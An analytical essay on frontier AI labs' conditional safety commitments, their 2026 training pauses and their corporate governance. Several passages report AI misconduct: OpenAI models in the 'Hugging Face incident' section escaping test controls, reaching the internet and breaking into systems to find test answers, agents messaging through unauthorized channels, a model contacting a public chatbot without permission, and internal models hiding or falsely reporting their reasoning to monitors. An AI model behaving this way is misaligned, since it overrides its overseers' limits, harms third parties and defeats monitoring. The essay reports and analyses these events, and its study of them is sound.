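The July revision also narrowed the threshold for automated research. AI now has to be a plausible cause of a doubling in the rate of progress, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if computing power and efficiency gains normally amount to a ninefold increase each year, they would amount to an 81-fold increase in a year at double speed.

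In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's private risk report. On 10 November Anthropic told prospective shareholders it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, because it did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

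The determination commits Anthropic to doing ambitious security research, keeping comprehensive records of its AI development, systematically testing its models' alignment, and publishing reports on all of this. It doesn't require the company to stop, and it would require a delay only if Anthropic had a clear lead or all its competitors had strong safeguards.

The same announcement would have had larger consequences under the earlier policy. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously used the threshold in version 3.0 for its highest level of research automation, which was above the level at which it had to make a case that it had made the risks acceptably low. Anthropic would probably have had to produce that case, pause, or invoke the exception for careless rivals. The promise it withdrew in February might therefore have applied in November. A few weeks later, Anthropic chose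 to delay its next large training run, though its policy had not required it to.

### What other companies have put in writing

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was careful, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. The trigger would typically be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise doesn't depend on OpenAI expecting a catastrophe.

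The clause makes sense in terms of the two-player games. Suppose that OpenAI's AGI would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe and its rival's 20%, and that each is equally likely to win. If OpenAI leaves, the overall risk falls from 35% to 20%, which is enough to justify leaving when a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough to qualify, and it has strong reason to think that none is. The clause also would not apply to a careless rival, which is the kind that people who hold the lock-in view usually worry about.

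OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses danger more directly. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI committed to halting further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. One such capability was fully automated AI research. A model would qualify if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it made possible a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That threshold is much higher than Anthropic's doubling. OpenAI is also trying to reach it. Pachocki writes that the company focuses its research on self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. If OpenAI succeeded before specifying the safeguards, that version of the framework would require it to stop.

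The same version allowed OpenAI to loosen its requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than one would expect from the lock-in view. But if a rival had already made disaster very likely, OpenAI could more easily argue that it was adding little to the risk, just as the shared catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model.

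Google DeepMind moved in the same direction a year before Anthropic. It said in its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous without them. In the February 2025 revision, it presented its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

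Meta and Microsoft published frameworks that same month. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack if it could not reduce the risk. This promise would not apply if a rival had an equally capable model, because Meta's would no longer be unique. That version of the framework also left out the danger that an AI might escape human control. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce, with no exception for rivals. xAI's framework of August 2025 mentioned temporarily shutting down a system in an emergency, which would be a much smaller step than giving up on training a better one.

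These companies had all signed a broader promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. Each agreed to define a level of severe risk that it considered intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. The Seoul text makes no exception for cases where rivals are careless, but it lets each company set its own limit and provides no penalty for exceeding it. Anthropic's procedure for continuing when the industry's overall risk is high is hard to reconcile with that commitment, unless the company counts only the risk that its own models add.

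| Promise | What would make the company stop | Effect of a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | A risk above a limit that the company sets | None stated |
| OpenAI charter (2018) | A careful rival close to AGI | The clause does not apply |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A "Critical" capability without adequate safeguards | OpenAI may loosen its safeguards, on conditions |
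| Google DeepMind framework (May 2024, revised February 2025) | A warning level reached before safeguards are ready | Since the revision, DeepMind's adoption of its precautions may depend on others |
| Microsoft framework (February 2025) | A risk it cannot sufficiently reduce | None stated |
| Anthropic policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A clear lead, or safeguards weaker than those of careful rivals | No commitment to delay |

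If each lab waits for the others to be careful, all of them could keep their conditional promises without any of them stopping. They could also keep those promises if every lab were careful. Like players in a stag hunt, the labs need a reason to expect restraint from one another, and these promises don't give them one.

### Does the change of 2026 show that promises fail?

Anthropic's policy history fits the lock-in view in one respect. The company kept its commitments while they were easy to meet, but withdrew the most demanding one, a promise to pause, as it came closer to applying. It named competition as the main reason, and Google DeepMind had already made its own precautions depend on what its competitors did. If Anthropic had expected to keep its promise regardless of what its rivals did, it would not have needed to remove it.

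Anthropic had never begun a pause, so it did not abandon one under pressure. Its leaders also did not believe that the next model would probably kill everyone. The old policy called for a pause when safeguards lagged behind capabilities, which could happen when the chance of catastrophe was a few per cent or less. Someone who refuses to stop alone at a 2% chance of catastrophe may still stop alone at 95%. In Grace's game with an uncertain catastrophe, for instance, a player whose rival is racing should race too at 2%, but should stop at 95%. It would be irrational for that player to keep a promise to stop at 2%, and withdrawing the promise would not show what the player would do at 95%.

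However, Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise for extreme danger. It now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, so it could have committed to stopping whenever it reported a chance of losing control above one-half, whatever its rivals did. A company certain that it would stop then would have given up little by saying so. Instead, the policy only requires Anthropic to justify continuing, and Amodei's promise for the extreme case appears in brackets in an essay nine months later. There may be innocent explanations. Such a figure is hard to estimate and would alarm investors, and people seldom write rules for situations where they think the right choice is obvious.

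That last explanation also limits how much we can learn from these documents. A written commitment is most useful when the danger is moderate and caution is commercially costly, so leaders are tempted to continue. Leaders who were nearly certain they were about to die would not need a policy to make them stop, and those who wanted to continue could rewrite it, as Anthropic did.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would use it as an excuse to weaken theirs. They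 thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

They also pointed out that if a leading lab stopped because it could not make its next model safe, governments and competitors would have strong evidence that it took the danger seriously, since stopping is expensive. In *Racing to Ruin*, too, seeing one firm stop persuades the other. A company that publishes an alarming report but carries on gives its rivals much less reason to believe it.

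## What companies did when danger signs appeared in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back models or halted some training because of danger, without waiting for their rivals to do the same. How much this proves depends on what each company gave up and what its leaders believed at the time.

### Keeping Claude Mythos off the market

In April Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos, its most capable model, to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave access to selected organizations that could use it to strengthen their defences. The Blaze lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among them. It also notes that in 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2, a text generator that later models far surpassed, too risky to release. That precedent gives sceptics some reason to suspect that Anthropic's decision was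 a form of advertising.

Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos, but its own staff kept using it. By August they were using Mythos 5 and a stronger model, "Model 2", heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which it described as one of many exploratory versions it trains in ordinary research.

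A model withheld from sale may still help its maker race by producing code and data for new models, so withholding it is weak evidence that the company would stop building better ones. By early September, Anthropic also had a version called Fable, with stronger safeguards for general use. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had just updated both models to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals.

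### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mostly looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of AI agents escaped and hundreds joined the attack.

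OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an unauthorized channel and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security failure on 5 July could have stopped the activity but, as with Challenger, they did not know how significant the May warning was. Engineers rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. OpenAI noticed the intrusion on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on 21 July.

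OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on 18 August and added that the largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research, and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026).

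The largest run restarted on 28 August. Even if the hold began as soon as OpenAI connected the intrusion to Hugging Face, it lasted only about five and a half weeks.

OpenAI said the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total figure. Its new monitoring, which will continue after the pause, uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A lab with a fixed supply of computing power would therefore get about a sixth less work out of whatever it monitored this way.

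Fortune noted that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). His colleague Leo Gao had written in July that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. The pause is a small counterexample to the broadest reading of Gao's claim.

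### Astra crosses a threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the July incident. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and learn to exploit them without human help. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue.

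On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. It also concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Within days, OpenAI began rolling the model out as GPT-6 Astra, as Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September.

OpenAI did more than its Preparedness Framework required by starting to restrict work before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. But the framework called for a halt, and OpenAI never stopped all work on the model. It also decided for itself when the safeguards were adequate. It confirmed the danger and declared it manageable in the same announcement, 25 days after first raising the alarm.

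OpenAI may also have been late to raise it. Some AI safety experts argued in July that the Hugging Face attack itself showed a Critical level of ability, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

Some tests showed improvement. In one based on the July incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of harmful requests that testers had disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for the older model, but it still let through about one in twelve. OpenAI attributed the better behaviour to several long-running projects, so it is hard to know how much the pause contributed.

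OpenAI initially restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a handful of partners, even though Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that the company regards sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

### A smaller escape and another halt

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest training run restarted, another OpenAI model escaped its restrictions. While doing an information-search task without permission to use the internet, it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed this to a configuration error that gave a research model limited access.

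Although this breach was much less serious than July's, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. Micah Carroll, who leads its preparations for self-improving AI, wrote that the company had stopped all inference (any use) of its most capable models until it could harden its systems further. OpenAI resumed training in October, so the training pause lasted at most about five weeks.

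Kahn concluded that the August security improvements had not been enough. By then, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before 20 July, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Transluce, an independent research organization, reported signs that an OpenAI agent had also tried to attack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

The September halt is in some ways stronger evidence of restraint than the summer one. OpenAI had already lost weeks of work and had just released a major product, and no outside company appears to have suffered serious damage this time. OpenAI could also have repaired the fault while the models kept running. But its leaders had judged in August that it was safe to restart, and within a month that judgment proved wrong.

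### Anthropic delays a training run

Amodei had by then called for the whole industry to slow down. In his September essay, he worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be an enormous disaster, but nearly everyone would survive it.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

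Anthropic also paused launches of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. This addresses the weakness of the Mythos decision, which let Anthropic use a model to speed up its own research while customers waited for it.

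Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6–12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A delay of that length could erase half of a company's three-month lead over its closest rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of a 6–12 month lead.

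Anthropic has postponed one training run by six weeks, while the rest of its research and development continues. In the AI Futures Project's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland suspects the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the same model predicts a delay of about two weeks in the full automation of that research and about four weeks in the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

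Amodei compares the delay with the gaps between companies, while Lifland asks when dangerous capabilities will arrive. If Lifland is right, Anthropic's research has hardly slowed, and the delay is weak evidence of whether the company would let a rival overtake it. But Lifland's estimate leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks of security work could reduce the danger even if the next generation of models arrives almost on schedule.

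Anthropic may have given up very little by delaying the run. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a trick. The independent evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could help settle this by checking whether the postponed run was ready to begin in November and what the computers did instead.

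| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, April | Hacking ability | General release | Months, until a version with stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI slows training, July to August | The Hugging Face incident and early results from Astra | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | Two weeks for some training, up to five and a half for the largest run |
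| OpenAI restricts Astra, August to September | A possible "Critical" rating, later confirmed | Work below the new security standard, and wide access to the strongest hacking abilities | About four weeks before a general release with restrictions |
| OpenAI halts training again, September to October | A model's limited access to the internet | Training and use of its most capable models | At most about five weeks |
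| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | No incident; a higher standard for security and alignment | One pretraining run | At least six weeks |

### Whether rivals slowed too

Anthropic did not match OpenAI's August slowdown. In a 186-page report that month, it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards it had set out, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios called this a bit of a reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic released updates to Fable and Mythos around the time OpenAI announced its limits on Astra.

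Anthropic had made a smaller concession earlier in the summer. After its own models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported in September. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August and blamed a mistake by an outside testing company, as *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported. The Anthropic and Meta models had internet access, by design or by accident. Of the incidents disclosed by then, only OpenAI's involved a model escaping from a closed test, according to ABC News.

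Goertzel writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, and that Hassabis did so more cautiously. Endorsing a slowdown is easy and is not evidence that xAI or Google DeepMind slowed any training. A lab's silence would not prove that it had kept training at full speed, either. OpenAI's two-week pause began in late July, by Kahn's account, and was already over when the company announced it on 18 August. Reuters asked when the slowdown had begun but got no answer, according to its report *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

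That secrecy makes the summer pause a poor test of whether one company's restraint persuades others, as happens in *Racing to Ruin*. OpenAI's competitors learned of the two-week pause only after it ended, so they had no chance to respond. They could see the hold on the largest run for ten days at most. Anthropic's November delay is easier to respond to because Amodei announced it while it was under way. But a rival that expects Anthropic to start training in January may just wait.

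Neither company made its pause conditional on what Chinese labs did. That is some evidence against the claim that foreign competition rules out any delay, although a company with a lead of six months or more can lose a few weeks and still be ahead.

### Other reasons to pause

Companies may have acted for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's July disclosure "very obviously a PR announcement first". A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its power, which OpenAI was trying to sell to defenders. But Jacob Coxon insisted in his resignation post, quoted by Axios, that insiders' fear "is not a marketing stunt".

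The halts are harder to explain as publicity than the announcements are. OpenAI could have boasted about its models' abilities without stopping its largest training run, and it gained nothing obvious by admitting that it had ignored early signs or that its security improvements had failed.

Legal exposure is a more plausible motive. Hutchins noted that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear, and that the crime requires knowingly breaking into a system. OpenAI could say in July that it had not foreseen the attack. If it had continued with the same tests and controls, that would have been harder to say after another attack. This may help explain why OpenAI first stopped the work in which models could run code or reach the internet.

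Companies that expect regulation may also show restraint in the hope of milder rules. By August members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it was delaying Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Amodei said Anthropic's measures demonstrated its belief in the principles he wanted Congress to adopt. But he was asking for stricter rules than existed, and the White House had resisted his September call, so he was not simply giving the government what it wanted.

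Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Amodei was very worried, but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Amodei announced the training delay in an essay less than two weeks after the listing. That timing may have protected the share sale from awkward questions, although a company interested only in its share price would have had little reason to slow down just afterwards.

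A company may also pause just to fix a problem that threatens its own interests. In July the agents took over one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the company had to answer for an attack on somebody else's systems. Such losses fall on one firm, so they don't cancel out the way a shared catastrophe does in Tan's model. In OpenAI's position, even a company with no concern for humanity would have wanted to fix its security before running those models again. The summer and September pauses therefore fit a version of the lock-in view in which companies respond to private losses but not shared ones.

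Self-interest could also explain part of Anthropic's delay. Protecting a model's weights better lowers the risk of misuse, but it also stops competitors from stealing years of work. Self-interest explains the alignment work less easily, though customers also prefer models that do what they are told. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act in ways that outsiders cannot easily see.

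### How much the pauses prove

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down alone in 2026, which contradicts the strictest lock-in view, that no company can risk doing so, whatever its motives. OpenAI halted important training twice without a promise from anyone else, and when it restarted, it cited better security rather than competitors catching up. Anthropic then postponed a major run, though no incident had forced it to.

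The halts are still consistent with a more moderate lock-in view, which allows for brief stops that don't weaken a company's position. Each training halt lasted weeks, while the leading American companies may be months apart, by Amodei's account. Both companies continued other work and intended to resume training. Neither has yet had to decide whether to stay stopped as a rival overtook it.

The companies' leaders also did not hold the belief that the exit view requires. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley argued that someone with an estimate like Amodei's 25% has good reason not to stop alone if he thinks other companies would be more careless. According to Fortune (2026), Samuel Marks said that worried companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors and partly because of commercial pressure.

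As the danger signs accumulated, the two companies slowed some of their riskiest work while staying near the front. This looks more like pacing than racing regardless or leaving the race, and it resembles the leader's temporary slowdown in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. It may mean worse signs would bring longer pauses. But a company that accepts a six-week delay when the estimated chance of disaster is 25% might abandon the race at 99%, or it might never accept a delay of more than a few months.

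On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many people at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others said the companies should stop training new models entirely.

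The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would do little about the danger that appeared in July, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

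The account is anonymous and doesn't show how many employees favour a complete stop, or how likely they think a catastrophe is. It suggests that people inside the labs have moved closer to expecting catastrophe, the exit view's condition, than their leaders' public estimates indicate. But the people most inclined to stop apparently don't make that decision. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that those executives would put profit first.

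## Who could order an exit, and who could block it

A chief executive can halt a training run overnight, but the halt lasts only if the people who could dismiss the chief executive accept it, and it achieves little if the staff continue the work elsewhere. How each company divides control therefore determines who would have to expect catastrophe for it to leave the race.

### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of a class of shares that carry ten votes each. According to the company's 2025 filings, they held a little over half of all votes, roughly a quarter each. Together they can replace the whole board, so they could make the company stop pursuing AGI or reverse a decision to stop. Neither could do so alone if the other founder and the remaining shareholders opposed him.

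In Philippon's boardroom scenario, Hassabis convinces every director, though a real stop would need only a majority, provided the founders did not overrule the board. But Hassabis could not resist Alphabet's leaders for long. DeepMind's managers spent years seeking more legal independence from Google, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. If Hassabis refused to train a model that Alphabet wanted, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could appoint somebody who would.

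At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's belief is decisive because he is chairman and chief executive, and in 2025 he held about three-fifths of the votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites him as a founder with super-voting rights, which are meant to protect founders from shareholder pressure. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them.

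### OpenAI after its restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit that controls the company, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only about a quarter of it. But the Foundation alone appoints and removes the directors, so Microsoft and the other investors cannot vote them out.

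The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product, according to a statement by Delaware's attorney general (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), but this power is narrower than the power to order an exit. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so a veto over releases would not have prevented the attack. To end training against management's wishes, the Foundation might have to appoint new company directors willing to do so.

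The Foundation's board and the company's board consist of almost the same people. Delaware required the Foundation to have at least two directors who did not also sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A year later, it had two out of 11, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, they would need the support of at least four directors who also sit on the company's board.

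Christiano, who fears that humanity could soon lose control of AI, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he joined because OpenAI could greatly reduce that risk if it responded well. But he has only one of the board's 11 votes.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides power between its seven founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public. On most other matters, a single share that the founders hold jointly carries 50.1% of the votes, and public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%.

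The trustees could not order a halt themselves. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If Amodei refused to stop, they would have to install directors willing to dismiss him, and those directors would have to find a chief executive the staff would obey. That could take weeks, but Philippon expected that a board might have to decide at short notice.

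The trust also has few specialists in catastrophic AI risk. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists an empty fifth seat and four trustees: the head of a global health organization, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

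Investors used to hold that check. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), Anthropic's outside lawyers described a design in which a large enough majority of stockholders could act against the trustees, with the required majority growing as the company's technology became more powerful. In June, Fortune (2026) still described the investors' power as a kill switch. If Mowshowitz is right, the people who build the models are now best placed to overrule the trust.

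Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their joint share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Public shareholders would then decide any question put to a general vote, though the trust would still choose most of the board. The founders' share also disappears if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

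### What directors may do when the danger is extreme

Directors have more legal freedom to give up profit by leaving the race than people often assume, at least in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. Under Delaware's business judgement rule, courts defer to a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith, and if the decision had some rational business purpose. Directors who expected a model to kill everyone, including the shareholders, could easily justify stopping.

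Directors would have a weaker case for stopping if a rival were about to build the same thing. Stopping might then cost shareholders a fortune without making the catastrophe any less likely. In a 2010 case about the advertising site Craigslist, a Delaware judge ruled that directors of an ordinary company could not adopt a policy that openly aimed not to maximize its value for stockholders. Directors who said they were leaving the race purely for reasons of conscience might violate this rule. They would face less legal risk if they cited the company's liability for an accident, or the chance that a delay would make its product safer.

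Ignoring a warning also carries legal risks. In 2019 Delaware's highest court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the directors had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI company's directors who never asked about a well-documented danger could face a similar claim.

Being a public benefit corporation gives a company's directors more freedom to leave the race to AGI. Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In an extinction, the people affected would include everyone alive. But under Delaware law, only stockholders with a sufficient stake can sue over how directors strike this balance, so the public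 could not use such a suit to make them leave the race.

OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), its company board must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". Not for Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, considered this rule the most important improvement on OpenAI's original plan (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

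Even under that rule, directors could still make the main argument for racing. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its directors could sincerely conclude that humanity would do worse if a careless rival built AGI first. Anthropic's stated purpose likewise includes developing advanced AI. The law lets both boards set aside financial interests, but they would still have to decide how much danger their own company adds.

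### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board has tried once to impose a decision that the company's staff and investors strongly opposed. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the nonprofit board's six members voted to dismiss him: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

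Sutskever testified in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had prepared and sent the outside directors a 52-page document accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. The board shared almost none of this with the staff. Executives pressed the directors for examples over the weekend and got no satisfactory answer.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. But it had most of what it needed to carry on the work, including the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and a licence to use OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that week, "We are below them, above them, around them." After the directors chose a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, on Sunday night, Microsoft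 announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group.

On Monday employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which they said had promised all of them jobs. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Sutskever, who wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

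Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to the employees' revolt and enormous pressure from investors. Only one of the four directors who had voted Altman out, D'Angelo, kept his seat.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, and no court overturned their vote. They gave way because the staff, with Microsoft's computers and licence, could have rebuilt much of OpenAI without them. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Its board did at least try to impose a decision when it dismissed Altman, but it could not make the dismissal last.

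The directors were not trying to leave the race, however. They never claimed that a catastrophe was imminent, and they did not halt any training. Shear said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. An outside law firm that investigated for OpenAI attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes, so the board's ability to oversee safety was part of the dispute. But Sutskever testified that the directors had discussed a merger that would have put the leaders of Anthropic, another AI lab, in charge, which they would hardly have considered if they had wanted to stop building AGI.

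The staff's threat to resign would also have worked differently if the board had been trying to leave the race. Directors who want to stop training don't need to keep their researchers, as they would if they wanted the company to flourish under a new chief executive, and a mass resignation would even help them stop. But the researchers could resume the work elsewhere. In 2023 their departure might have moved frontier development from OpenAI to Microsoft, with little or no gain in safety.

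We also can't tell how the staff would have reacted to a better reason. They chose between a popular leader and directors who would not explain themselves. If Sutskever had shown them convincing evidence that the next model would probably kill them and their families, some of the 700 might have supported the board instead. A board planning an unpopular stop would need that evidence ready on the first day.

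### Investors and spending commitments

The follow-up to Philippon's log left open whether investors could force executives to build dangerous models. Ordinary shareholders at these four companies cannot do so by voting. Buyers of Anthropic's public shares generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote, and Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares in the company. Anthropic also warned buyers that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which would make it harder for them to complain that a halt surprised them.

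Investors have more influence when a company needs new money. In September, Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Staying private would spare OpenAI the pressure of a daily share price. But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the same time from private investors, who could refuse to fund a company that planned to fall behind.

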